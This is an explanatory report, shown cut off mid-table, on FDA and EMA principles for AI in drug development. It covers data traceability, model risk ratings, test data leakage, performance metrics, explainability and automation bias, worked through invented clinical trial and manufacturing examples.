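A company should document where its data came from, how it processed them and which analytical decisions it made. The records should be "detailed, traceable, and verifiable" and meet GxP requirements. The company should also maintain appropriate governance, including privacy and the protection of sensitive data, throughout the life cycle.

FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), a guidance document on health records and insurance claims, defines provenance as the origin of a piece of data and how it got into the record. It defines traceability as the method for finding this out, such as an audit trail, which logs each change, who made it and when.

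Suppose Drug A's sponsor trains its model on participants in the earlier trials and takes their blood results from hospital records. One input is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The table follows an invented creatinine result through stages adapted from the FDA's guidance, and then into the model.

| Stage | What happens to the value | What the company records |
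|---|---|---|
| Source | A hospital laboratory measures 1.4 mg/dL | Hospital, test method, unit, time of the sample, the participant's consent |
| Extraction | The hospital exports the result | Date, search query, who ran it, number of results |
| De-identification | The hospital replaces the participant's name with a code and shifts all of that person's dates by the same number of days | Method, who holds the key, who has access, remaining risk of re-identification |
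| Curation | The company matches the hospital's name for the test to a standard code and sets aside a duplicate from a second hospital | Version of the code list, rule for duplicates |
| Transformation | Software converts the result to 124 µmol/L | Conversion factor (88.4), rounding rule, software version |
| Selection | The company chooses this result because it is the last one before the dose | The rule, the reason for it, who decided and when |
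| Model input | Software subtracts the training average (80) and divides by the standard deviation (22), which gives 2.0 | Both figures, the dataset behind them, the model version |

An inspector can work backwards through these records. Multiplying 2.0 by 22 and adding 80 gives 124, and dividing that by 88.4 gives 1.4. The hospital can then use its key to find the original entry. Without the conversion factor or the training average, the inspector would have only a number with no unit or obvious meaning.

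The average and standard deviation in the last row should come from the training data alone. The EMA strongly encourages developers to separate their test data before any step that uses such aggregate figures, because otherwise information about the test patients leaks into the model. The company has to record which patients were included in the average.

Analytical decisions matter most when a result is missing. A common solution is to fill the gap with the average, which becomes 0 in the final step. The model then can't distinguish a participant whom nobody tested from one whose creatinine was exactly average. The FDA gives four possible reasons for a missing laboratory result:

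- nobody ordered the test
- someone ordered it but nobody carried it out
- the laboratory did the test but the result never reached the data source
- the result was there, but in an inaccessible format, or it disappeared during processing

A missing test result can be evidence about a patient's health if the doctor didn't order the test because the patient looked healthy, but not if the result was lost during processing. If the company records only that the value is missing, it can't tell these cases apart later.

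Verification and privacy conflict in this example. The inspector needs a way to get back to the patient's record, but each additional person who can do so weakens the patient's privacy. Leaving the key with the hospital is a sensible compromise. The good clinical practice guideline, quoted by Bregnhoj (2025) in *Data Governance*, also requires trials to have processes both to maintain the integrity and traceability of records and to protect personal information.

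The duty to protect personal data continues after a model has been trained on it. A model can memorise details of the people in its training data, and the EMA wants companies to assess whether an attacker could realistically extract them. If the training data are not fit for sharing, a company should take measures to anonymise personal data before moving the model to a less secure environment. Sending a trained model to a contractor may also disclose some patient data, even if the company protects its database carefully.

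Current practice seems weakest towards the end of the chain. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) notes that medical informatics has long studied provenance, but that developers rarely connect it end to end with the records of how they trained and evaluated a language model. A hospital may have a good audit trail and a developer may have a good log of its training runs, but with nothing to link a row in the audit trail to a number in the log.

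### 7. Model design and development practices

Developers should follow best practices in model design, system design and software engineering, and use "fit-for-use" data. They should consider predictive performance, interpretability (whether a person can trace how the model behaves) and explainability (whether the system can give reasons, often indirect ones, for an output). A company would have to justify its choice of model and data, and show how the design makes the model transparent, reliable, robust and able to work on new cases.

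### 8. Risk-based performance assessment

The company should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. It should use properly designed tests, with data and metrics that suit the context of use. For Drug A, a missed reaction is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, so an accuracy score that counts the two errors equally would be a poor metric.

### 9. Life cycle management

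A company should run a quality management system, scaled to the risk, that captures, assesses and addresses problems with the AI. It should also monitor the model on a schedule and re-evaluate it periodically, for example to address data drift. In the Drug A trial, drift could occur if a hospital changed how it measured creatinine. The evidence would be the schedule, the results and a record of how the company responded to them.

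### 10. Clear, essential information

Users and patients should receive clear, accessible information in plain language. The agencies list its subjects as the AI's context of use, performance, limitations, underlying data, updates, and interpretability or explainability. A statement for a participant in the Drug A trial might read like this, with invented figures:

> A computer program will decide whether you stay in hospital for 24 hours after your dose or go home. It uses your age, medical history and blood tests to estimate your risk of a serious reaction. The company tested the program on 400 people from earlier trials. It rated 250 of them as low risk, and one of those 250 had the reaction, so you could still have it if the program rates you as low risk. The company built the program with data from 1,000 other people. Few of them were over 75 or had kidney disease, so the program may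 work less well for people like them. It can show your doctor which test results counted most, but not fully how it reached its answer. The program will not change during the trial. If the company finds a problem with it, your trial doctor will tell you. If you go home and feel unwell, call the number on your trial card at any time.

If 20 of the 400 people had the reaction and the program put 19 of them in the high-risk group, the company could truthfully say that the program detects 95% of reactions. But a participant who is about to go home needs to know the chance of a reaction after a low-risk result. The trial doctor needs more detail, including how uncertain that estimate is. With only one case among the 250 people in the low-risk group, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 45.

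The final sentence of the statement goes beyond the tenth principle, because the agencies do not ask companies to tell people what to do if the model is wrong. The IMDRF's longer device principle comes closer, since it includes giving users a way to raise concerns with the manufacturer. It also covers acceptable inputs and performance in relevant subgroups, which a trial doctor would want to know. Its successor, the IMDRF's April draft on life cycle management, has a separate appendix on labelling.

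The drug principle is stricter about language than the device text on transparency. In the device text, the MHRA and its partners say that plain language may be appropriate in some cases and technical language in others, for specialised clinical users. The FDA and EMA call for plain language for everyone. This suits trial participants, but a toxicologist reviewing predictions about an impurity needs exact technical terms, and a patient has little use for information about the camera that checked a vial. The phrase "contextually relevant" gives companies room to adapt. Unlike the device regulators, the FDA and EMA don't discuss when to provide the information. For Drug A the timing is fairly obvious, because participants need the information before they agree to join the trial.

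### How much the qualifying words leave open

None of the ten principles contains "must" or "should" or names the person who has to act. Jones Day's *EMA and FDA Align on Good AI Practice in Drug Development* notes that the core concepts allow flexibility across different uses. Much of this flexibility comes from a few adjectives and one participle in the principles' wording.

"Fit-for-use" is the term least open to interpretation, at least in the United States, because the FDA has defined it. The data must be relevant, which includes having enough representative participants, and reliable, which means accurate, complete and traceable. A company that relies on this definition therefore has to consider whether its data represent the patients, even though the joint principles omit the device regulators' explicit rule about this.

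"Proportionate" allows a company to do less when the risk is low. Under the FDA's draft guidance, the agency may request minimal information about certain low-risk models, and all the information the guidance lists, or more, about high-risk ones. But the joint principles contain no risk scale, and the company makes the first estimate of its own model's risk. The company benefits from a low estimate, which is a good reason to discuss it with the regulator before doing the work.

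"Considering" is the weakest of the three. A company can consider explainability, decide that an opaque model predicts better, and still comply with the wording of the seventh principle. The same company might not satisfy the EMA, which says in its reflection paper that it prefers transparent models and accepts an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent models perform unsatisfactorily.

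The sixth principle, which covers data documentation, is firmer than the rest because the agencies don't qualify it with "proportionate" or "risk-based." On a literal reading, a company must keep the same detailed records for a minor model as for Drug A's. The FDA's draft guidance does scale documentation to risk, however, and most companies will probably follow it.

Where the wording leaves a choice, a company should write down its reasons at the time. For a high-risk use in a clinical trial, the EMA may ask for the full model architecture, the development and testing logs, the training data and a description of the data processing, unless it has already qualified the method for that use. The request can come when the company applies to run the trial, during an inspection, or when it applies to sell the medicine, which may be years after the team made its decisions.

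## How is the risk of an AI model judged?

The second principle calls for validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to the "determined model risk", and the fourth calls for a clear context of use. The FDA and EMA do not explain in the principles who determines the risk or how. The most detailed method is in the FDA's 2025 guidance, which was still a draft in September 2026, as Baser (2026) notes in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. The FDA sets out seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning evidence-backed trust in its performance for a particular context of use. In the first three, a company defines the question, defines the context of use and rates the risk. The other four cover testing the model and deciding whether it is good enough, and the risk rating determines how demanding they are.

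### The question and the context of use

Step 1 is to define the "question of interest", the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help to address. For Drug A, the medicine with the life-threatening reaction, the question is which participants are at low enough risk to go home after the dose. The question does not mention software because a company could also answer it with a medical examination or a blood test. The FDA expects companies to identify these other sources of evidence, such as laboratory experiments, animal studies, clinical trials or tests of a manufacturing process.

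Step 2 is to define the context of use, including whether the company will combine the model's output with other information to answer the question. The risk rating depends on whether it does.

The same model can have very different contexts of use. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* gives the example of a model that predicts how each trial participant would have fared without the new treatment. In a randomised trial with a control group, statisticians can use the predictions to compare the two groups more precisely. The result still depends on randomisation and on what happened to the patients, so the model has little influence. If the company drops the control group and compares treated patients with the predictions instead, the result depends heavily on the model.

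### The two parts of model risk

In step 3, the company rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to answering the question, compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA combines the two ratings in a matrix, in which model risk rises as either rating rises.

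The sponsor has to rate the consequence as if the model did not exist. The FDA tells sponsors to consider the question but not the context of use, and to account for both the severity and the probability of potential harm. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) describes decision consequence as "model-independent". Without this rule, a sponsor could count the same safeguard twice, once as a reason for low influence and again as a reason for low consequence.

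The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and then to harm, and adds that it is "not risk intrinsic to the model". The rating depends on how much people rely on the model and how dangerous the decision is, so a very accurate model can be rated high risk and a poor one low risk. Accuracy matters later, when the company has to show that the model performs well enough for its rating.

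The FDA works through two hypothetical examples introduced earlier, Drug A's trial and the camera that checks vials of Drug B, an injectable medicine.

| | Drug A, clinical trial | Drug B, manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after the dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Model's role | Sorts participants into low and high risk, using baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Analyses images of every vial to find deviations in volume |
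| Other evidence | None, since the model alone decides | Staff measure the volume in a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a participant could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment | High: a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

An underfilled vial of Drug B could cause harm indirectly, because a nurse may be unable to withdraw the labelled amount or may combine several vials to make up one dose. The FDA rates the consequence as high because volume is a critical quality attribute, a property that must stay within set limits for the medicine to be acceptable. Sampling reduces the risk to medium.

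That reduction depends on which errors sampling can detect. Suppose a partly blocked needle underfills 10 vials in a batch of 10,000, and staff measure 20 vials. The chance that they pick at least one of the 10 is about 2%. But if the machine underfills every vial, the first measurement will show it. Sampling therefore provides strong evidence about the batch as a whole but very weak evidence about any single vial. The FDA's low rating for influence makes sense for judging the batch, but if the manufacturer wants to know whether each vial is correct, the camera provides almost the only evidence and its influence should be rated high.

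### How the rating changes with one fact

Suppose Drug A's sponsor adds a blood test as an independent check. The test measures a substance that rises within six hours in four out of five people who go on to have the reaction. Staff test everyone the model rates as low risk and keep anyone with a raised level in hospital. In the invented figures used earlier for the patient statement, one in 250 people with a low-risk rating had the reaction. With the blood test, about one in 1,250 would have it at home.

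The model's influence is now lower, because the trial staff also use a second source of evidence to decide who leaves. The decision consequence is still high, because a person they wrongly send home is in as much danger as before. If the influence falls to low, Drug A has the same pair of ratings as Drug B, and its model risk falls from high to medium.

The figure of one in 1,250 assumes that the blood test works as well on people the model misclassified as on everyone else. If the test measures something the model already uses, both may miss the same people, and the test adds little. A doctor who only reads the model's score and signs a discharge form adds even less, because the model's influence is judged relative to other evidence and the signature provides none.

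The FDA does not explain how much weight to give human oversight when assessing a model's risk. Baser reports that PhRMA, which represents large drug companies in the United States, asked the agency how such oversight affects the risk assessment. ACRO (2025), an association of contract research organisations, asked for examples of oversight that had worked in real submissions.

The sponsor could also reduce the consequence. If participants spent the night in a hotel next to the hospital, with a nurse on call, a wrong decision would be less likely to end in death. The FDA counts that probability as part of the consequence, so the change could justify a lower rating even though the model would still be the only basis for the decision.

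The risk can rise in the same way. After two years without problems, Drug B's manufacturer might decide that the camera has made sampling unnecessary. Dropping the samples would raise the model's influence to high, and so raise the model risk, even though the software hadn't changed. A company that files its risk assessment with the software records could easily miss this, because the change happens in the testing laboratory.

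*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, suggests that a company first rate the risk of a use without any controls, and then the residual risk with them. The FDA's rating for Drug B already includes the sampling. With two ratings, the manufacturer would have a record that the use is high-risk without sampling and medium-risk with it, so anyone who proposed to end the sampling could see that this would make the use high-risk again.

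*VITAL* also raises the base rating as an agent gains autonomy, from retrieving information to acting and adapting on its own, and accounts for whether an action can be reversed. The FDA has no separate factor for either, and counts autonomy only to the extent that it increases the model's influence. This works for a model that produces one prediction, but less well for an agent that takes many small steps before anyone checks the result.

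### The engineering standard behind the method

The FDA took these concepts from V&V 40 (short for "verification and validation"), a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. It covers physics-based models, which calculate results from known physical laws. For example, an engineer might calculate where a hip implant will crack, then check the prediction by loading a real implant in a testing machine until it breaks.

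*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes this kind of validation, against well-controlled bench tests planned in advance. Drug A's sponsor can't run an equivalent test, because it can't send high-risk participants home to see who has the reaction. It has to rely largely on data from earlier patients, who may differ from future ones. The model also isn't based on physical laws, which would give the sponsor confidence in its predictions for patients unlike those in the data.

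The FDA says in a footnote that the standard was written for physics-based models and that it uses only the high-level concepts for the question, the context of use and the risk. These concepts apply well to AI models, because how much people rely on a result and how much harm an error would do don't depend on how the model works. The harder problem of deciding what evidence is enough for an AI model begins at step 4.

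FDA staff had already applied V&V 40 to medicines before the AI guidance. At a workshop summarised in *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling*, Colleen Kuemmel of the FDA presented a white paper that applied V&V 40 to models of how a drug moves through the body. Researchers have also applied it to a simulation that predicts how patients respond to different doses of new tuberculosis treatments. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* rated the simulation's influence as low, because clinical studies would mainly determine the dose, and the consequence as medium, because a slightly wrong dose might make the treatment less effective but would probably not cause serious side effects. The overall rating was "medium–low", a grade that does not appear in the FDA's two examples.

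ICH M15, the international guideline on models in drug development, also adapts concepts from V&V 40, and its scope includes machine learning. The FDA issued the guideline in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). It applied in the EU from 23 July 2026, according to the EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The two agencies therefore already share a vocabulary for model risk, at least for the models that M15 covers.

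Under M15, a company has to rate each factor as low, medium or high and justify every rating. If the two ratings differ, the more influential one may determine the model risk. A model with low influence and a high decision consequence could therefore be rated high-risk, whereas the FDA rated the model in its Drug B example medium-risk. The two texts do not conflict over that example, because M15 is not meant for factory cameras. But a company that uses machine learning to choose a dose could defend either a medium or a high risk rating.

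ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) shows how much reasoning regulators expect behind a rating. A company sells a medicine at a dose of 4 mg per kilogram of body weight, and wants permission to offer a fixed dose as well. Instead of running a new trial, it simulates drug levels in patients of different weights. The example rates three factors:

- **Model influence: medium.** The simulation and the earlier trials both contribute substantially to the answer.
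- **Consequence of a wrong decision: medium.** At half the usual exposure to the drug, 95% of patients were still in the effective range, so the consequence for efficacy is low. Exposures up to twice the usual level caused no serious side effects, but the data are too limited to exclude rare ones, so the consequence for safety is medium.
- **Model impact: high.** Regulators would normally expect a clinical study for a new dosing regimen.

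The first two ratings give a medium model risk. Model impact is separate from risk and measures how far the company's approach departs from what regulators usually require. The FDA's AI guidance has no equivalent rating, but an unusual approach is still a good reason to talk to a regulator early, even if the risk is modest.

### The EMA's two categories

The EMA's reflection paper uses two categories instead of a matrix, and a model can belong to both, one or neither. A model's use has "high patient risk" if errors affect the safety of humans or animals. It has "high regulatory impact" if its regulatory consequences are substantial, for example because it affects the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial (the main result used to judge the medicine).

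The EMA classes a model that helps determine who should receive a medicine, or at what dose, as having both high patient risk and high regulatory impact. It also considers using a model to assign treatments or doses in an early trial a high risk to patients, although most data analysis at that stage is low-risk. In drug discovery, a model can have low regulatory impact if poor performance would harm only the developer.

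If a model falls into either category, the EMA wants the company to test it on newly collected data and to re-evaluate it after any non-trivial change to the software or hardware that supports it. If a vendor supplies the model, the EMA expects the vendor to have provided the technical details through the agency's qualification procedure, in which the agency assesses a method for a stated use. The FDA's demands increase gradually with risk, so a borderline rating matters less than it does in the EU.

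The agencies also differ on what contributes to risk. Both say the degree of risk depends on the context of use and the model's influence, but the EMA also includes the technology and the quality of the data. If Drug A's sponsor trained its model on poor data, the EMA would count this as part of the risk. The FDA's risk rating would stay the same, and the problem would emerge when the sponsor tried to show that the model was credible. A careful company would do much the same work for both agencies, but its risk assessment for one could look incomplete to the other.

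The two categories replaced the single "high risk" category in the EMA's 2023 draft. The agency changed its wording in the final version after the EU's AI Act gave that phrase a specific legal meaning, as Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development*. In its *Response public consultation EMA AI reflection paper* (2023), Health Action International had asked for concrete indicators of high-risk use and for a statement of which risks count: those to patient safety, to scientific rigour, or also to people's access to treatment. The final categories cover patient safety and, less directly, scientific rigour, but do not mention access. The EMA left requests for more prescriptive detail to future guidelines.

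It is useful to distinguish harm to patients from damage to evidence, because an AI model can spoil a trial's result without harming anyone in the trial. The FDA's definition of consequence is broad enough to include flaws in the evidence that regulators rely on, but its two examples do not show this. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, a research centre, told the agency that both concern harm to patients instead. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes this comment and several others.

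### Three uses under both schemes

The table applies each agency's definitions to three invented uses in a late-stage trial of a cancer medicine. The ratings are interpretations, not decisions by the agencies.

| Use | FDA draft guidance | EMA reflection paper |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone decides who enters the trial | High risk, if the medicine could seriously harm unsuitable patients | High patient risk, and high regulatory impact if the approved use will depend on the model |
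| A model alone measures tumours on scans for the primary endpoint | High risk, because a wrong result could lead to approval of an ineffective medicine | High regulatory impact, and high patient risk only if doctors also use the measurements in treatment |
| A language model drafts the trial report and staff check it | Outside the guidance, if the draft does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of the results | Within scope, but the EMA names no category |

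The schemes agree most closely on patient selection when the model decides alone. If the model only searches hospital records for candidates, and trial doctors check each one against the entry criteria, the schemes may differ more. In the FDA's scheme, the doctors' checks reduce the model's influence and probably make the risk medium. Under the EMA's definitions, the use might not fall into either category, because an unsuitable candidate whom the doctors reject comes to no harm. But the doctors never see the people the model misses. If it misses most older patients because their records are less complete, the trial may provide little evidence of how well the medicine works for them. Neither rating necessarily reflects this problem, since the doctors correctly assessed every candidate they were given.

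For the tumour measurements, the agencies differ most when radiologists also measure every scan independently. Those extra measurements could reduce the model's influence to low and the FDA's risk rating to medium, as with Drug B. The EMA also considers how much weight the evidence carries, but its example of high regulatory impact is any effect on the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial. A company seeking approval from both agencies should plan for the EMA's stricter treatment.

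The FDA's rating also depends on how broadly the company frames the question. If the question is whether a patient's tumour has shrunk, the model may be the only evidence. If the question is whether the medicine works, survival data and patients' symptoms also count, so the model's influence looks smaller. M15 explicitly allows the question to be broader than the model's intended use. This is reasonable, because regulators care most about the broader question, and a wrong answer to it is usually at least as serious. But it also lets the company lower the model's influence rating without adding any evidence, so a reviewer should check whether the other results are independent of the model.

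The schemes differ most over AI tools that draft the trial report. The FDA does not rate the risk of a drafting tool that qualifies for its exclusion. The EMA does not exclude drafting, and it asks for close human supervision when AI drafts the official product information for doctors and patients. It warns that language models can produce text that is plausible but wrong or incomplete, and expects companies to check both the facts and the language before submission. A trial report isn't product information, but the same precautions would make sense for it. If the tool also selected which side effects to describe, it could affect the reliability of the results, and the FDA's exclusion would no longer apply.

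### Objections and the agencies' replies

Companies and patient groups broadly supported the FDA's risk-based approach. But some warned that key elements were too vague to work in practice, according to The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*. The FDA sets no numerical thresholds separating low, medium and high for either influence or consequence. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that develops tools for drug research, was among those that asked for a clearer explanation of the matrix.

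In the ICH's fixed-dose example, the company must keep simulated drug levels within certain limits. The ICH wrote these limits as letters, such as "Y%", and explained that it did not want to set a precedent for other medicines. It says companies should set the values case by case, from the clinical evidence. This is a good argument against universal limits on performance, because missing one reaction in 250 may be tolerable for a mild rash but unacceptable for heart failure.

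The argument is weaker for the risk ratings themselves. Two companies with the same model and the same supporting evidence should get the same rating, but three undefined words do not ensure this. ACRO suggested a practical solution: publish anonymised cases from real submissions, including unsuccessful ones. A dozen such cases would let a company compare its model with others without committing the FDA to a number.

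ACRO also identified a gap concerning linked models. Suppose one model extracts laboratory values from doctors' notes, and Drug A's model uses them to predict the reaction. The FDA doesn't specify whether the company should rate each model, the whole chain or both. ACRO wants sponsors to choose and explain their choice. Rating the chain seems essential, because an extraction error could send the wrong person home, even if the extraction task looks minor on its own. The eighth principle supports this, since it calls for assessing the complete system.

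A more basic objection is that a company has an interest in giving its own model a low risk rating. The agencies address this mainly through early consultation. The FDA describes risk assessment as a judgment that companies and the agency make together, and it "strongly encourages" companies to discuss the rating and the testing plan with it before they carry out the plan. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) points out that a company can often agree on the question, context of use and risk with the FDA before it has a finished model. At that point, the company has spent little money on the model and has less reason to defend a low rating. The EMA always recommends that companies contact it when the regulatory impact may be high.

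Consultation works well for a company that knows its model is risky, but one that has underestimated the risk has less reason to ask for it. For some uses, there is also no obvious meeting to request. The FDA acknowledges this for pharmacovigilance, where a company may complete all seven steps alone. PhRMA and the biotechnology trade group BIO both asked for clearer advice on when to approach the agency. BIO also wanted the FDA to state that models with little or no risk need no credibility plan or report. That would spare companies pointless paperwork, but a company that rated its own model as low-risk might then never have to show the FDA that rating.

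The agencies also reply that their requirements are proportionate to risk. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, and the EMA adjusts its scrutiny to the risk and regulatory impact. This answers the complaint that the rules burden harmless uses, but it doesn't correct a wrong rating, because the amount of scrutiny depends on the rating. The EMA's fixed examples protect better against wrong ratings, because a sponsor can argue at length about whether its model's influence is medium or high but can't easily deny that the model affects the primary endpoint.

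## How is a model tested and monitored?

Once a company has rated a model's risk, it has to show that the model works well enough for that rating. The FDA and EMA address this in their seventh, eighth and ninth principles, on development, performance assessment and life cycle management, but don't give a procedure. Steps 4 to 7 of the FDA's draft guidance come closest to one. In these steps, the company plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The EMA's reflection paper adds stricter rules for late-stage trials.

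The FDA works through its examples, Drug A and Drug B, only up to step 3. It says the right tests depend on details of a development programme that a hypothetical case can't capture. Companies therefore get a long list of things to describe but no example of an acceptable test result.

### Describing the model

In step 4, the company writes a credibility assessment plan. It first describes the model's inputs, outputs, architecture (such as a type of neural network), features and parameters, and explains why it chose this approach. A feature is a measurable property such as a patient's age or creatinine level. A parameter is an internal number that affects how the model turns features into an output.

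During training, the developer runs the model on past patients whose outcomes are known, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss function. The FDA wants a description of this function because it affects which errors the model makes. For Drug A, suppose one patient in 20 has the reaction, and the function gives equal weight to a missed reaction and an unnecessary night in hospital. Training can then produce a model that rates nearly everyone as low risk.

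The company also has to explain where its labels came from. For Drug A, someone decided which past patients had had the reaction, and the model will reproduce any consistent mistakes in those decisions. If the developer started from a model already trained elsewhere, the FDA wants to know which data it was trained on and how the developer obtained the model. Much of this can stay general at a first meeting, but the company needs to present at least the question, the context of use, the risk rating and a list of proposed tests.

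### Training, tuning and test data

Developers need three sets of data. They use training data to set the parameters and tuning data to compare a few trained versions, such as ones with different architectures. They use test data to measure how well the finished model performs. The FDA wants test data that are independent of the other two sets, perhaps from a different clinical trial or health care system, or from different batches in a factory. A company that uses the same data in more than one set has to explain and justify the overlap.

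It is hard to keep test data independent of the model's development. The EMA warns of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the people or software building the model. The same patient may appear unnoticed in two clinical databases. A sponsor's past trials may share characteristics that make their patients' outcomes easier to predict than those of new patients. Even general knowledge of past trial results can leak. For example, a developer who has read that a drug reaction mostly affected people taking a second medicine may add use of that medicine as a model input. Testing the model on patients from those same trials will then overstate how much the input helps.

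The EMA also allows a test set to be used only once. If the model does badly and the developer changes it, the new version needs completely new test data. Reusing a test set can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten versions on the same test set, which contains 20 patients who had the reaction, and each version truly detects 90% of reactions. Any one version has a 12% chance of detecting all 20 by luck. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of the ten detected all 20. The developer could then report a 100% detection rate for a model that misses one reaction in ten. The FDA has no equivalent rule, although its demand for a justification would cover this kind of reuse.

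Leakage is one reason the EMA wants newly collected data for models with high patient risk or high regulatory impact. Such data can't have leaked into earlier development, and they reflect how hospitals treat patients now. RAPS reported that the EMA clarified this requirement after comments on the draft.

### What the test results mean

Suppose, using invented figures, that Drug A's sponsor tests its finished model on 1,000 new trial patients. All of them stay in hospital for 24 hours, as in the earlier trials, and their doctors don't see the model's ratings. A wrong rating therefore harms nobody, and staff observe every reaction. Fifty patients have a reaction.

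| Model's rating | Had the reaction | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 47 | 323 | 370 |
| Low risk | 3 | 627 | 630 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the reaction whom the model rated high risk, which is 47 ÷ 50, or 94%. Specificity is the share of patients without the reaction whom the model rated low risk, which is 627 ÷ 950, or 66%. The model missed three patients, who would have had a life-threatening reaction at home if the sponsor had acted on the ratings. A patient rated low risk had a 3 in 630, or 1 in 210, chance of this.

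Accuracy, the share of all ratings that were right, is 67.4%. A rule that sent everyone home would be 95% accurate and would miss all 50 reactions. The EMA therefore prefers measures that hold up when one outcome is much rarer than the other. It names the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table:

(47 × 627 − 323 × 3) ÷ √(370 × 630 × 50 × 950) = 0.27

A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than chance would score 0.

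How well a model appears to perform can depend heavily on the measure used. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a review that pooled studies of AI tools, found that tools for identifying eligibility criteria in patients' records had an accuracy of 93% but a sensitivity of only 80% (confidence interval 76% to 84%). *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports on a heart failure trial in which a language model and the study staff both checked whether patients had symptoms of the disease. The model's accuracy was 97.9% and the staff's was 91.7%, but the gap was wider on the Matthews coefficient, which was 0.924 for the model and 0.721 for the staff.

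The coefficient has its own weakness for Drug A. Its low value of 0.27 mostly reflects the 323 people who would have stayed in hospital unnecessarily, and the sponsor may consider that acceptable for detecting 47 reactions. Another common measure on the FDA's list is the area under the curve. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* explains that it summarises how well a model separates two groups across all possible cut-offs, with 0.5 meaning random guessing and 1.0 meaning perfect separation. But the sponsor will use only one cut-off, and the area doesn't show how many people the model would miss at that cut-off. The sponsor should therefore report the number of missed cases alongside any other measure.

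The FDA wants every performance estimate to come with a confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. The 95% interval for the specificity of 66% runs from about 63% to 69%. The interval for the sensitivity of 94% is wider, from 83% to 99%, because the estimate depends on only 50 people. In another 50 patients with the reaction, the model might miss one or might miss eight.

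The EMA encourages companies to set thresholds in advance. If Drug A's plan called for a sensitivity of at least 90%, the sponsor could say that the model passed with 94%, but a cautious reviewer would reply that the lower end of the interval is 83%. To raise the lower end above 90% with the same 94% sensitivity, the sponsor would need more than 200 reactions in its test data, and so more than 4,000 patients, which is a very large number for a medicine still in development. A plan should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval.

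Performance is harder to measure in small groups. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients were over 75. Five of them had the reaction, and the model detected three. That is a sensitivity of 60%, compared with 98% for younger patients (44 of 45), but with only five cases the confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. This is too wide to establish whether the model works for older people. If the training data also included few older people, the EMA would expect the company to state this limitation in the model's documentation and to recommend another method for cases that the model doesn't suit.

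### Opaque models and their explanations

Under the seventh principle, developers consider interpretability and explainability along with predictive performance. A simple points score is interpretable because a doctor can add two points for high creatinine and one for age, and see exactly why a patient's total is above the cut-off. Nobody can follow a neural network with a million parameters this way, but a separate method can produce an explanation of a particular output.

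The EMA names two such methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the opaque model's predictions for patients similar to the one in question. SHAP takes the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. Suppose the average prediction is 5%, and it rises to 9% using only the patient's age, 15% using only creatinine, and 25% using both. Creatinine adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after age, an average of 13. Age adds 4 or 10, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the full difference of 20 points. With more features, SHAP averages over all possible orders or estimates that average.

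These explanations account for the model's output whether or not it is correct, but they can still expose a mistake. For images, the EMA wants maps that show which areas influenced the result. If such a map showed that a model grading biopsies relied on a pen mark on the slide, a pathologist would know not to trust the model. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance on AI and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

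The EMA prefers transparent models. To use an opaque one, a developer has to show that transparent models do not perform well enough or are not robust enough. The developer must also supply a general rationale, details of the architecture and tuning, the test results, and a plan for monitoring the model and managing the risks of its opacity. The agency recommends that developers discuss such models with it in detail, through scientific advice or its qualification procedure.

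A transparent model that does slightly worse than a neural network does not necessarily perform "unsatisfactorily". If a points score missed four of Drug A's 50 reactions and a neural network missed three, the difference could easily be luck, and the score might be satisfactory on its own. A developer who wants to use the network should therefore also build a good transparent model and test both, because without the comparison it cannot show the EMA that the transparent model falls short. The FDA states no preference for transparent models. It acknowledges that people may find it difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and it asks the company to describe in its submission how it developed the model.

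### Testing the people along with the model

When a person takes part in the decision, the FDA wants a company to test how well the person and the model perform together. This fits the eighth principle, which is to assess the complete system. People change their judgment when they see a model's output, so a company can't work out their combined performance by testing each separately.

Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest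 experimental estimate of this bias.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
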